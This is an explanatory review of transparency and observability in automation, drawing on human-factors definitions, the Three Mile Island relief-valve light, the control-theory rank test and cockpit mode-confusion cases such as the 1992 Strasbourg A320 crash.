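# Transparency in automation: showing a system's status and explaining what it does

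## What an operator can be told about automation, and what transparency and observability mean

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Aircraft, ships and power plants depend on it, and in most of them a person still monitors the machine and has to step in when it goes wrong. That person needs to know something about what the machine is doing. In human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, one name for this need is transparency. One way to meet it is to display the system's status, meaning its mode, current task and progress. Researchers disagree about whether displaying status is enough.

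Take an autopilot holding an airliner at 33,000 feet. Its display could give the pilot five different sorts of information:

- what it is doing (altitude-hold mode, target 33,000 feet);
- why (the crew selected that altitude, and the nose is coming up because the aircraft had begun to sink);
- how well (20 feet off target at the moment, and seldom worse than that in smooth air);
- what it will do next (stay level until a programmed descent begins in 40 miles);
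- where its competence ends (it can adjust the controls only so far, and past that point it will disconnect and hand the aircraft back).

An automated system's status includes what it is doing and, to a small extent, how well it is doing it. For example, an autopilot's report that it is "20 feet off target" is status because it describes the present moment, but a record of how the autopilot copes with rough air is not.

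The difference can matter a lot. Suppose ice builds up on the wings and nobody adds power. The autopilot holds altitude by raising the nose, and the aircraft slows, while the display still correctly reads "altitude hold". A pilot who looks only at the mode and the altitude has no warning that the autopilot is nearing the limit of what it can do, and may get control back when the aircraft is close to a stall.

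A good pilot would probably notice the airspeed and work out what was happening. Human factors researchers call this ability situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who gave the idea its standard form in 1995, called it "a state of knowledge" about a changing environment and divided it into three levels. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) summarises these as perceiving the basic elements, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near term. The pilot in the ice perceives the mode, nose angle and falling speed, comprehends that they are connected, and projects a stall.

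A display does the second and third steps for the pilot only if it was designed to. Otherwise the pilot needs a mental model, a working understanding of how the system behaves. The best argument that status might be enough is that someone who knows the autopilot thoroughly can read two words on a panel and supply from memory why it is doing something, what it will do next and what its limits are. But this works only if the mental model is accurate and stays accurate. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) predicted that this would get harder with systems that learn, because their functions and capabilities can change after operators have finished training.

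A good mental model also doesn't help a person who has stopped looking. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. Lee and See review some of the evidence. People whose only job was to monitor automation detected almost all of its failures. People who also had other tasks did worse, and researchers found the same when they repeated the experiment with highly experienced pilots and again with infrequent faults. In one flight simulation, participants monitored an automated engine-status display while they steered and managed fuel. The engine readings were visible throughout, but handing the engine task back to participants for ten minutes substantially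 improved their detection of later failures.

An operator who switches off an automatic pump controller and takes over can no longer watch it work, so cannot tell whether it has recovered from a fault. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust does not fully return after the fault has gone.

### Seeing into and seeing through

Engineers in this field use "transparency" in two opposite senses. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy's nuclear programme, calls them seeing-into and seeing-through. Seeing-into transparency lets the operator see the automation's goals, activities and inner workings. Seeing-through transparency lets the operator look past the automation to the task, as through a clean window.

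The second meaning is used in teleoperation, the control of robots at a distance. Van de Merwe and colleagues explain that with a fast link, good feedback and an immersive display, the operator handles the remote object as if there were no automation in between. Designers of computer networks and mobile communications also use the word this way.

Hiding automation's workings from the user is a respectable goal. Electronic stability control, which silently compensates when a car loses grip during braking or steering, saves thousands of lives a year, and Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. But the different meanings of "transparent" cause trouble when people from different disciplines work together. An engineer asked to make a system "transparent" could deliver a detailed display or no display at all, and could cite some discipline's literature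 to defend either choice.

Skraaning and colleagues therefore propose calling the seeing-into sense "apparency". They found the word in Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, although the seeing-through sense is common in teleoperation. They still wrote "seeing-into transparency" through most of their own report, and van de Merwe and colleagues agreed that "apparent" was the better word but kept "transparency". Human factors research generally uses "transparency" to mean seeing-into, and this report does so from here on.

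The same nuclear report also classifies systems by how much the operator can see. A glass box shows everything, while a black box shows only inputs and outputs. A system can be a black box for two different reasons. Engineers can fully model the software in fly-by-wire flight controls, and they hide it from the user because they consider it robust enough. A deep-learning system is opaque because people cannot readily follow how it works, whatever its designers would have preferred. Skraaning and colleagues add a translucent box between the glass box and the black box. It would give operators a simplified rationale, enough to justify relying on the machine, without fully explaining how it works. A translucent autopilot might warn that it was nearing the limit of its control without showing the calculation. The researchers found no existing method for designing translucent systems.

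### Four attempts at a definition

Researchers who all mean seeing-into still differ over what the operator should get.

Endsley, Bolte and Jones (2003) defined transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system", and the National Academies committee later adopted this wording. It defines transparency by its effect on a person without specifying how to achieve that effect. A machine simple enough for anyone to follow would count as transparent with hardly any display, and simplifying the algorithms is one of the remedies Lee and See recommend.

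Lee and See's 2004 article does not define transparency, although Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, credit them with defining it as communicating information that lets operators form an appropriate mental model and an appropriate level of trust. The 2004 article sorts the information on which trust rests into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record and its reliability. Process is how it operates. Purpose is why its designers developed it and the range of uses they intended, which is different from why it took a particular action, such as raising an aircraft's nose. Lee and See wanted displays to show past performance and how it depended on the situation, along with the algorithms' intermediate results in a form operators could understand. They also insisted that designers aim for appropriate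 trust rather than greater trust.

Chen and colleagues, working at the US Army Research Laboratory, treated transparency as a quality of the interface. A transparent interface lets an operator understand an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". They arranged this content in a scheme modelled on Endsley's, with one level each for current state, reasoning and projected outcomes. They also denied that transparency should make people trust a machine more, since an operator who can see that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less.

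Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), who tested the idea on licensed nuclear operators, give the fourth definition in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Their principle is that the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and/or effects should be "directly observable in the human–system interface".

The autopilot's five kinds of information give a rough way to compare the four.

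| | Doing | Why | How well | Next | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley, Bolte and Jones | not named | understandability | not named | predictability | not named |
| Lee and See | current operation | process, purpose | reliability, past performance | predictability | range of application |
| Chen and colleagues | current state | reasoning process | performance | future plans, projected outcomes | constraints, uncertainty |
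| Skraaning and Jamieson | activities | goals | effects | not named | capabilities |

The gap in the bottom row makes some sense, because an operator cannot yet observe what a machine will do next and a display can only show a plan or a prediction.

That last definition describes transparency in terms of what is observable, so the two concepts overlap. Observability has its own literature in human factors, where it means that designers must let operators see what the automation is doing and will do next in relation to the process it controls. (In control engineering, the word has a separate, mathematical meaning, which concerns working out a system's hidden state from its measured outputs.) Van de Merwe and colleagues list transparency, observability and explainability among the names researchers give to the quality that opaque automation lacks, and they used all three as alternative terms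 when searching the literature. Chen and colleagues, however, cite earlier work that treats observability as one of four elements of transparency and uses the word to mean a frame of reference that operator and automation share.

There is therefore little to gain from setting transparency against observability. The real disagreement is over whether only status should be observable, or also reasons, limits and intentions. The 2019 wording uses "and/or" in its list, so an interface that shows only the automation's activities satisfies it. The broadest definition in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), a study of automated assistance in decision-making, also allows this, because it says transparency enables the user to understand what the automation is doing "and/or why". Showing status alone falls well short of the principle as Skraaning and colleagues restated it in 2020. They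 added inner workings and performance to the list and joined it with "and", explaining in a footnote that they kept encountering new expectations about what transparency should contain.

Operators' limited attention is a serious argument for showing them less. Skraaning and colleagues thought a radical seeing-into approach to advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators, and Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount there was to read. But leaving information off a display doesn't always reduce the operator's work. The pilot in the ice, given only a mode and an altitude, has to work out the danger from other instruments and memory, and van de Merwe and colleagues point out that judging an agent may be easier when the relevant information is directly available. Whether showing more increases or reduces the operator's work presumably depends on the task and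 the quality of the display, so it can't be determined from the definitions.

### Display transparency and explainability

In 2022, the National Academies committee addressed the breadth of system transparency by dividing it into two components. Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of the system's actions, as part of situation awareness. Explainability provides the logic, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation in retrospect. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) makes nearly the same distinction. It describes display transparency as current and prospective, while explainable AI is primarily retrospective and helps build mental models.

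The committee based its argument for the division on how much time the operator has. A pilot or soldier in a fast-moving situation cannot absorb a long explanation, so they will decide mainly from the display. Explanations will help later, by improving the mental model they bring to the next event. When there is time to read and think, the display and the explanation can both directly inform the decision.

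The committee's view of transparency allows a display to give reasons as well as status. It counted plans, predicted outcomes and uncertainty among the things a transparent system should convey. It also noted that an explanation can accompany a decision, or even come before it, when the system's designers anticipate the question. For example, an autopilot panel that read "descending: speed too low" would be giving a reason in real time.

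The committee cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust to the point of over-reliance, even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information. Explanations can also be too long. Some AI explanations, which one group of researchers calls soliloquies, set out the system's entire chain of reasoning when the listener wanted only a fraction of it.

The committee also reports Miller's (2021) view that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system's performance while it works, so their understanding has to come from training and briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards, rather than from the display in the moment. The committee left the question open for research.

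Researchers agreed more on what a transparent system should convey. The committee compared their lists and found that most include the system's current state, meaning what it is doing and which mode it is in, if it has modes. It also found general agreement on goals, plans and progress. Beyond status, the committee held that people need to be able to understand a system's behaviour and recommendations to the degree that these affect their decisions, which generally means showing the system's reasons, its capabilities and limits, and how it might err. By that standard, a system that recommends where to divert with a failing engine needs to explain much more to the pilot than an autopilot holding altitude on a calm day.

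## The valve light at Three Mile Island and the formal test of observability

Designers who ask whether to show operators only a system's status, or also its reasons and limits, assume that the status is accurate. In 1979, a status light at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania misled the operators who relied on it, even though it worked as built.

The plant's second reactor kept its cooling water under high pressure so that it did not boil. A large tank called the pressurizer, about half full of water with steam above, controlled that pressure. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opened automatically and let steam and water escape down a drain pipe.

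The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped just after 4 a.m. on 28 March. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as it should. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. The pressure fell, and at 13 seconds the valve should have closed, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity, through the valve and a second line.

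A light on the control panel showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, so the light reflected the command to close. The command had gone out correctly, and the operators assumed that the valve had closed.

The control room had this light only because the same valve had stuck open about a year earlier. The plant's owners therefore had good reason to think that operators might need to know whether the valve was shut, but the light could not show this. A backup valve, called the block valve, could have stopped the flow. The commission concluded that if the operators had known to close it, the accident would have been little more than a minor inconvenience for the company.

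Operators can also miss an accurate light. Two other lights on the panel correctly showed that valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed when they should have been open. An operator checked that the emergency pumps were running but noticed neither light. A yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The crew took eight minutes to discover the closed valves, although the delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

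### The other evidence of an open valve

The operators had plenty of other evidence that the relief valve was open, including the hot drain pipe below it. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But the pipe usually ran hot because one valve or another leaked slightly. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, told the President's Commission that he remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. He recalled seeing about 230°F during the accident (the recorded data reached 285°F) and attributed it to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. That explanation would have been plausible for the first few minutes, but less so as time went on.

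At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building around the reactor. The temperature and pressure in the building rose, and the operators turned on its fans and cooling equipment. One operator, Edward Frederick, learned that the sump held more than six feet of water and confirmed it on the computer. He recommended turning off the sump pumps because he did not know where the water came from and it might be radioactive.

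These responses made sense for each sign taken separately. In terms of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, the operators perceived the signs but did not comprehend that a single open valve explained them all. The commission blamed this on their severely deficient training.

The most damaging misreading concerned the water level in the pressurizer, which rose for most of the first several minutes while the system was losing water. It did so for different reasons at different times:

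- From 48 seconds, the pumps were adding water faster than it was escaping through the valve.
- Just before two minutes, the steam generators boiled dry, so the cooling water heated up and expanded.
- At five and a half minutes, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer.

By then the water level in the pressurizer could be high even while the reactor was emptying. The operators took the high level to mean that the system had plenty of water. They had also learned in training to keep the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because that would make the pressure harder to control and might damage the equipment.

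Two large emergency pumps had started automatically at about two minutes and were injecting roughly 1,000 gallons a minute. Frederick shut one of them down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising level had made him think the pumps were injecting too much water. The operators also began draining water from the system. The commission found that the emergency pumps would have prevented damage to the core if the crew had left them running, even with the relief valve stuck open.

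The pressure was falling all this time, which should have made the operators doubt their reading of the level. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and was puzzled, because he had never seen a high level together with a low pressure. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had seen this combination in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open. They also interfered with the emergency pumps, but the reactor was at only 9 percent power and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so the incident had no serious consequences. The President's Commission found that an engineer at the manufacturer, another at the Tennessee Valley Authority and an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had each recognised the danger more than a year before Three Mile Island, but nobody warned the companies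 that ran the plants.

The control room made diagnosis harder. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the operator Craig Faust told the commission. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, argued in a supplementary statement that the instruments had enough range to diagnose the problem, but that the control room displayed only part of that range and the operators misinterpreted some of the readings.

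### The rank test

Pigford's view raises the question of what it means for a set of measurements to be enough. Control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines and processes, has an exact answer for systems that follow linear equations:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the system's state, a list of the quantities that determine how it will behave, and x′ is the rate at which they change. The inputs u are actions taken on the system, such as pumping water in, and the measurements y are the instrument readings. The matrices A, B and C describe how the state evolves, how the inputs affect it, and which parts of it the instruments measure.

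The system is observable if someone who knows the matrices and the inputs can work out the whole state from the measurements over time. (This is narrower than observability in the human-factors sense, since it leaves open whether any actual person would notice or understand the readings.)

The test uses the measurements and their rates of change. The measurements give Cx. Their rate of change is CAx + CBu, and because the inputs are known, subtracting CBu leaves CAx. The second derivative gives CA²x in the same way. If the state has n quantities, one can stop at CAⁿ⁻¹, because later terms only combine earlier ones. Stacking the matrices from C to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives a matrix whose rank is the number of independent facts the measurements provide about the state. If the rank is n, only one state fits the readings.

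Suppose a tank contains h litres of water. A pump adds u litres a minute, and the tank leaks at a constant but unknown rate q. Then h′ = u − q, and q′ = 0 because the leak is constant. The state is the pair (h, q), and A has the rows (0, −1) and (0, 0).

If the operator has a gauge that shows the contents, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0, −1). Those rows are independent, so the rank is two and the operator can find both unknowns. The gauge gives h directly, and the operator can calculate the leak from how fast h changes, without a sensor on the leak. If the pump is adding 10 litres a minute and the contents are falling by 5 litres a minute, the leak must be 15 litres a minute.

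If the gauge is removed and any leak comes from a drain valve, the operator might have only a light showing that the valve has received the command "close". The light stays the same whatever h and q are, so C and CA are both (0, 0) and the rank is zero. The operator can't tell a full tank with no leak from a nearly empty one with a serious leak.

This describes fairly precisely what was wrong with the light at Three Mile Island. The light showed the command sent to the valve, which is an input and so belongs in u. The operators read it as the valve's actual position, which is part of the state, x.

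Command lights are still useful, because an operator who can see both the command and the valve's position can distinguish a jammed valve from a controller that never sent the command to close. Those faults need different repairs. A display is misleading when it shows only one of these signals in a way that the operator can mistake for the other.

Jamieson and Vicente (2005), in *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces*, wanted interface designers to respect distinctions of this sort. Their framework, taken from control theory, separates the human, the automation and the plant (the physical process under control). For a relief valve, an interface based on it would distinguish what the operator asked for, what the controller ordered and what the valve did. Jamieson and Vicente showed that, a quarter of a century after Three Mile Island, automation interfaces in some nuclear plants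 still did not make the framework's distinctions. They also applied the framework to modes of automation and used it to evaluate other researchers' design guidelines. They found that it gave insights often missing from those guidelines, and they added guidelines of their own.

### When the operator's model is wrong

Showing the valve's commanded state separately from its actual position would have fixed the light, but not the problem with the pressurizer level, which was already an actual measurement of the tank.

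The rank test takes the matrices as given, so it can only show that measurements are sufficient for someone whose model is correct. In the earlier tank example, water flows in at 10 litres a minute and leaks out at 15, so the contents fall by 5 litres a minute. If steam bubbles form in the water and their volume grows by 10 litres a minute, the gauge, which measures the water and steam together, will show a rise of 5 litres a minute. Even with a working gauge, an exact figure for the inflow and correct arithmetic, an operator who still believes h′ = u − q will conclude that the leak is only 5 litres a minute and that the tank is filling, and will probably turn off the pump.

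A better model has four unknowns: the water, the leak, the volume of steam and the rate at which the steam is growing. The gauge gives only the sum of water and steam, and its rate of change gives only the difference between the steam's growth and the leak. That makes a rank of two where four are needed. So someone with the better model would know that the gauge could not settle the matter, and would look for a second measurement. (A gauge for the volume of steam would bring the rank up to four.)

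The operators at Three Mile Island had other measurements. The commission thought the falling pressure, together with a constant temperature after the emergency pumps came on, should clearly have alerted them to a loss of cooling water. They had the readings they needed but lacked the understanding to trust the pressure over the level.

At least two things could therefore have prevented the damage, either one on its own. With an accurate valve light, the operators would probably have closed the block valve, and if they had understood the level correctly, they would have left the emergency pumps on.

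A light showing the relief valve's position is cheap, and a crew can read it with little effort even with a hundred alarms sounding. Understanding the plant helps in more accidents, because cooling water can also escape through a broken pipe or another valve, where that light would be no help. The President's Commission gave weight to both, finding that the operators had relied on the valve's indicator light and that their training was deficient. It also rejected earlier investigations' view that "operator error" was the fundamental cause, because that didn't explain why the operators were so confused.

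### Interface design as sensor selection

Several researchers have tried to turn the formal question into a tool for designers. In the NASA report *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) treated it as a question of correctness, asking whether the display provides the necessary information about the machine. In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) went further and proposed that a computer choose what to display.

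They treat the interface as the output y. Each readout the designer might include is a possible row of C, and the computer searches for the smallest set of rows that meets two conditions. The first is situation awareness, which they define as the user's ability to work out the parts of the state that matter for the task and how those parts are changing. The second condition depends on how much the user trusts the automation.

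Both conditions rely on a number that Vinod and colleagues call the user information index. Like the rank test, it counts the independent dimensions of the state that a user could reconstruct from the display. It is more conservative, because the count stops where the automation's own inputs affect the rate of change. The gauge on the leaking tank therefore scores one rather than two, since finding the leak meant subtracting the inflow.

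Their small example is a robot that moves along a line and carries a camera. Its state consists of position, velocity, acceleration and camera direction, and the user has to keep the velocity above a minimum. A position readout scores three, because the user can work out velocity and acceleration from how position changes. A velocity readout scores two. An acceleration readout scores one and fails the task, because the user can't work out velocity from acceleration without knowing the starting velocity.

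The trust condition sets a minimum score, from one for a user with high trust to four for a user with the least. At the two highest levels of trust, either position or velocity alone is enough. At the next level, position is the only single readout that is enough, and at the lowest level the user needs both position and camera direction. Vinod and colleagues reason that a user who distrusts the automation needs to see more of what it is doing, while a user who trusts it can leave more to the machine and might find extra information overwhelming.

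They then applied the method to a standard model of a power grid, reduced to 54 generators, in which an operator has to maintain the power flow to one substation. The possible readouts were the phases of the generators, meaning where each one is in its electrical cycle. The number of readouts that the method chose depended on trust and on the condition of the grid:

| Trust in the automation | Normal operation | Every other generator down |
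|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 15 |
| Moderate | 22 | 17 |
| None | 54 | 28 |

The fall from 17 to 15 in the top row shows that the mathematics can improve on common sense. An obvious design would show the 17 generators directly connected to the substation. With every other generator down, the network's connections make two of those readouts redundant, because the user could in principle infer them from the rest. The search took about 27 hours on a laptop-class processor, but checking every combination would have been infeasible.

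The qualification "in principle" matters because Vinod and colleagues assume a user who can work out everything the displayed readings and their rates of change imply. They leave aside how the interface presents the information, and they tested the designs by computation, without operators. The robot example shows how far the results can be from ordinary usability. The user's whole job is to watch the robot's speed, yet the method never prefers a speedometer to a position readout, and at one level of trust it rules out the speedometer as a single display. The method also doesn't account for how long the user has to process the information, and the crew at Three Mile Island had about five minutes before the water began to boil. The survey *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction* (2022) describes a different model, by Drexler and colleagues, in which whether a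 driver reaches comprehension or projection depends on the time available to process the information.

The trust condition is also flawed because it measures only how much of the state a user can reconstruct, not whether the added information is relevant. When the grid is operating normally, a moderately distrustful operator must be shown five more generators, and any five that aren't already on the display will satisfy the condition. It's hard to see why readouts from arbitrary generators would reassure anyone.

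The method also requires a numerical value for trust. Vinod and colleagues suggest measuring it with a questionnaire, or with behaviour and physiological signals if the value is to change as the user works. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* reviews the research and concludes that a credible measurement of an operator does not necessarily identify a psychological state, so the second option calls for caution.

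Too much trust is a harder case, and the 2020 method excludes it. The operators at Three Mile Island trusted the valve light, and the trust condition implies that people who trust their automation can manage with less on the display. The other condition offers some protection, because even the most trusting user must be able to work out whatever the task requires. But this protection assumes that the automation is correctly designed and does what the user wants, so that the user can safely delegate to it everything the display leaves out. The operators had delegated the relief valve to the automation in this way, and the valve stayed open even though the automation correctly commanded it to close at the right moment.

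## Cockpit mode displays that pilots could see and still misread

An airliner's mode display shows the mode the autopilot is actually in, unlike the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed only what the valve had been commanded to do. Pilots have still misread mode displays, and their mistakes led researchers to ask for displays that do more than report status accurately.

In the 1980s airlines began buying aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replaced most of the dials. The core of these cockpits is the flight management system, a computer that can fly most of a route by itself. Pilots can type in the whole route and let the system follow it, or dial a single target, such as a heading or rate of climb, into a panel below the windscreen. Each of these ways of flying is a mode, and the mode determines which targets the system follows and how.

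Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the system in the Boeing 737-300 and found that its mode could change for three reasons: the pilot selected a new one, the aircraft reached a target and the system switched from climbing to holding altitude, or the system switched modes to protect the aircraft. For example, if a pilot in vertical speed mode requested too steep a climb, the aircraft slowed, and the system dropped the requested rate and switched to "level change" mode to keep the airspeed safe. The rate of climb could then change dramatically even though nobody had touched the controls.

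The attitude display, the screen that shows the aircraft's pitch and bank, showed each mode change as a short abbreviation. To know what the aircraft would do next, a pilot had to read the abbreviations together with the targets on the panel and the route on the map, and remember what each mode did with those targets.

### Surprised pilots

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Because so few replied, pilots who had trouble with the automation may be overrepresented. But Earl Wiener had earlier given the same statements to Boeing 757 pilots, and over half of those with more than a year on the aircraft also said the automation still surprised them.

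Researchers call these events automation surprises, and the pilots' descriptions of them are more informative than the ratings. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded, most often from vertical speed to level change. Another 38 concerned the logic of vertical navigation, in which the computer calculates the descent path. In one of these, a controller had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruising altitude stored in the computer. All the right modes were engaged, but the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where the display showed the descent would begin. By the time the pilots worked out why, they were well past that point and their speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. They started the descent themselves, and the computer then put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet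 a minute to get back to its path.

Sarter and Woods followed the survey with a simulator study of 20 airline pilots. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 and had about 1,000 hours each in glass cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both the second pilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods built the flight around situations that would expose a pilot who had lost track of the modes.

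Just before take-off, for example, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle pushes the thrust levers forward, so the levers will advance again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the automatic throttle. During the climb, the instructor pulled on the control column, which overrode part of the active mode, and the pilot had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the chosen altitude. Near the end, the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed. If that happens above 1,500 feet, the pointer for the signal disappears, the aircraft keeps descending at its current rate, and the only warning flag is on a standby instrument.

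The pilots managed the routine tasks well. Most of their difficulties came in unusual situations with little time to think, and about two-thirds of the pilots did not realise that the automatic throttle was in control during the abandoned take-off. Sarter and Woods attributed the difficulties to poor mode awareness, meaning that pilots had lost track of what the automation was doing and would do next, and to gaps in their mental models of how the modes worked. A study of twenty pilots in a training simulator can't establish how often these difficulties occur on real flights, but most of the pilots were experienced, and the simulator had all the relevant cockpit instruments.

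### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The main source on the crash is the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), written by a commission of investigation.

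The crew had planned to follow a radio beam down towards one end of the runway, then circle to land from the other. The controller warned that this would mean a delay, so they accepted a different approach in which they had to manage the descent themselves. The controller gave them headings to shorten the route, but these left the aircraft to one side of the approach line. The captain suddenly had to correct the track, prepare the aircraft for landing and start down at about the same time. He had 162 hours on the A320, and his co-pilot had 61.

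The approach called for a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, and the captain had mentioned this in his briefing. The A320's autopilot could hold either an angle or a rate of descent. The pilot chose between them with a push-button in the middle of the control panel, then set the value with a knob further to the right. Both modes used the same knob and the same display window. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" in angle mode, and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33" in rate mode.

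The descent began at the correct distance from the airport but settled at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800. The aircraft hit a mountain about a minute after the descent began, in darkness and with no visibility.

The commission said it could not establish with certainty why the descent was so steep. The flight recorders did not store the selected mode or value, so the investigators simulated the last turn and the start of the descent in each mode and compared the results with the recorded flight. In angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet a minute. The autopilot normally kept within 50 feet a minute of its target, so the aircraft was almost certainly in rate mode.

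This could have led to the crash in two ways, both of which the commission judged "quite probable". The crew may have believed they were in angle mode, either because they forgot to switch or because they pressed an identical button next to the knob, which changed the units for altitude. Or the captain may have known he was in rate mode and dialled 33 because he remembered that number from the briefing. The commission considered a faulty button or a corrupted value very improbable, but could not rule out either. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the US aviation regulator's account of the crash, calls the confusion of modes "highly probable", which is stronger than the commission's finding.

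Whichever explanation is right, the crew then had most of a minute in which to notice the mistake. The commission went through what they could have seen:

- The window showed the mode as well as the number, but in letters a third of the size of the digits, which a pilot could read only from directly in front.
- The main flight display also showed the mode, and drew a box around any new mode for ten seconds. To read it, a pilot had to look within about two degrees of it. If the captain had pressed the wrong button, the clue he needed was the absence of a change.
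- Pilots learned to check every setting on the main flight display. That display did not show the selected angle or rate of descent.
- The guidance bars on the same display were centred, as they should be when an aircraft is following its instructions. They made the descent look normal.
- The vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet a minute. Beyond that, the pilot had to read a two-digit number, which turned amber about 40 seconds before the crash.

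The captain did look at that screen. Twenty-eight seconds before impact he extended the airbrakes, evidently because he saw that the aircraft was going too fast, but he didn't ask why it was speeding up. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. Their navigation screens showed a detailed map that helped with this, but no side view of the descent or the ground below.

The commission explained that people filter what they see through their existing picture of the situation. A pilot who believes the autopilot is handling the descent correctly will see little reason to check it, and may explain away any sign of trouble he notices. The instruments were good enough when the crew knew what the aircraft was doing, but could not be relied on to alert them if they were mistaken.

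The commission also criticised the crew for leaving out many of the announcements the airline required, speaking very little to each other, and failing to compare their height with their distance from the airport, as the procedure demanded. One such comparison, nine miles from the Strasbourg radio beacon, could have revealed the problem while there was still time to climb.

To certify the A320, regulators required it to show the crew which mode was active, and it did. Test crews flew 50 real flights and 20 simulated ones, and observers noted 97 errors. None suggested that the cockpit's design had led crews to misunderstand the modes, although the commission could not reconstruct for certain which modes the crews had used. The requirement was only that the information be displayed. A crew under pressure could still fail to notice it, and the tests evidently didn't reveal how easily this could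 happen.

### What Norman and others wanted instead

Two years before the crash, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman had argued in *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990) that poor feedback caused the accidents people blamed on too much automation. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to a first officer. To the captain, the flying is automatic in both cases. If something began to pull the aircraft to one side, the first officer would probably remark that flying straight was taking more and more effort. The autopilot would silently correct for the pull until it could correct no further.

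Norman had in mind a 1985 case in which an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific and the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust. The crew did not grasp how much it was compensating, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before they recovered. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had described the same danger in industrial plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects until they are out of control. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

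Norman thought automation was at an awkward level of intelligence. It could take over the work in normal conditions, but it couldn't handle every abnormal one or keep up the informal commentary that people give each other as they work. He concluded that designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

Norman's comparison is persuasive for the 747 but fits Strasbourg less well, because Air Inter's autopilot wasn't making growing corrections that it could have reported. A human pilot told to descend at "thirty-three" might have asked what the captain meant, which supports Norman's comparison. But the human pilot in the next seat didn't notice the rate of descent either.

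In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) held that automation needs to be observable and directable from the start. Observability, in the human-factors sense, means that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to.

In six reports from the 737-300 survey, pilots described being unable to leave approach mode when they had to, an example of poor directability. In one case, a controller suddenly told the crew to stop descending and turn left. The pilots tried the modes for holding altitude and choosing a heading, but neither would engage, so they turned off all the automatic flight systems. At Strasbourg, by contrast, the captain could have reduced the descent by turning the knob, but he didn't know that he needed to.

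Christoffersen and Woods argued that a system's observability depends on how much work it takes to get meaning from its data, so putting the data on a screen is not enough. They wanted feedback to reduce that work.

A cockpit display should highlight events. Most displays show only the current state, so users have to remember the previous one and spot the difference. The box that appeared for ten seconds around a new mode label on the A320 was meant to help, but it marked only the change of label, and pilots looking elsewhere could easily miss it. It would have been more useful to highlight that the aircraft was now descending four times as fast as the approach required.

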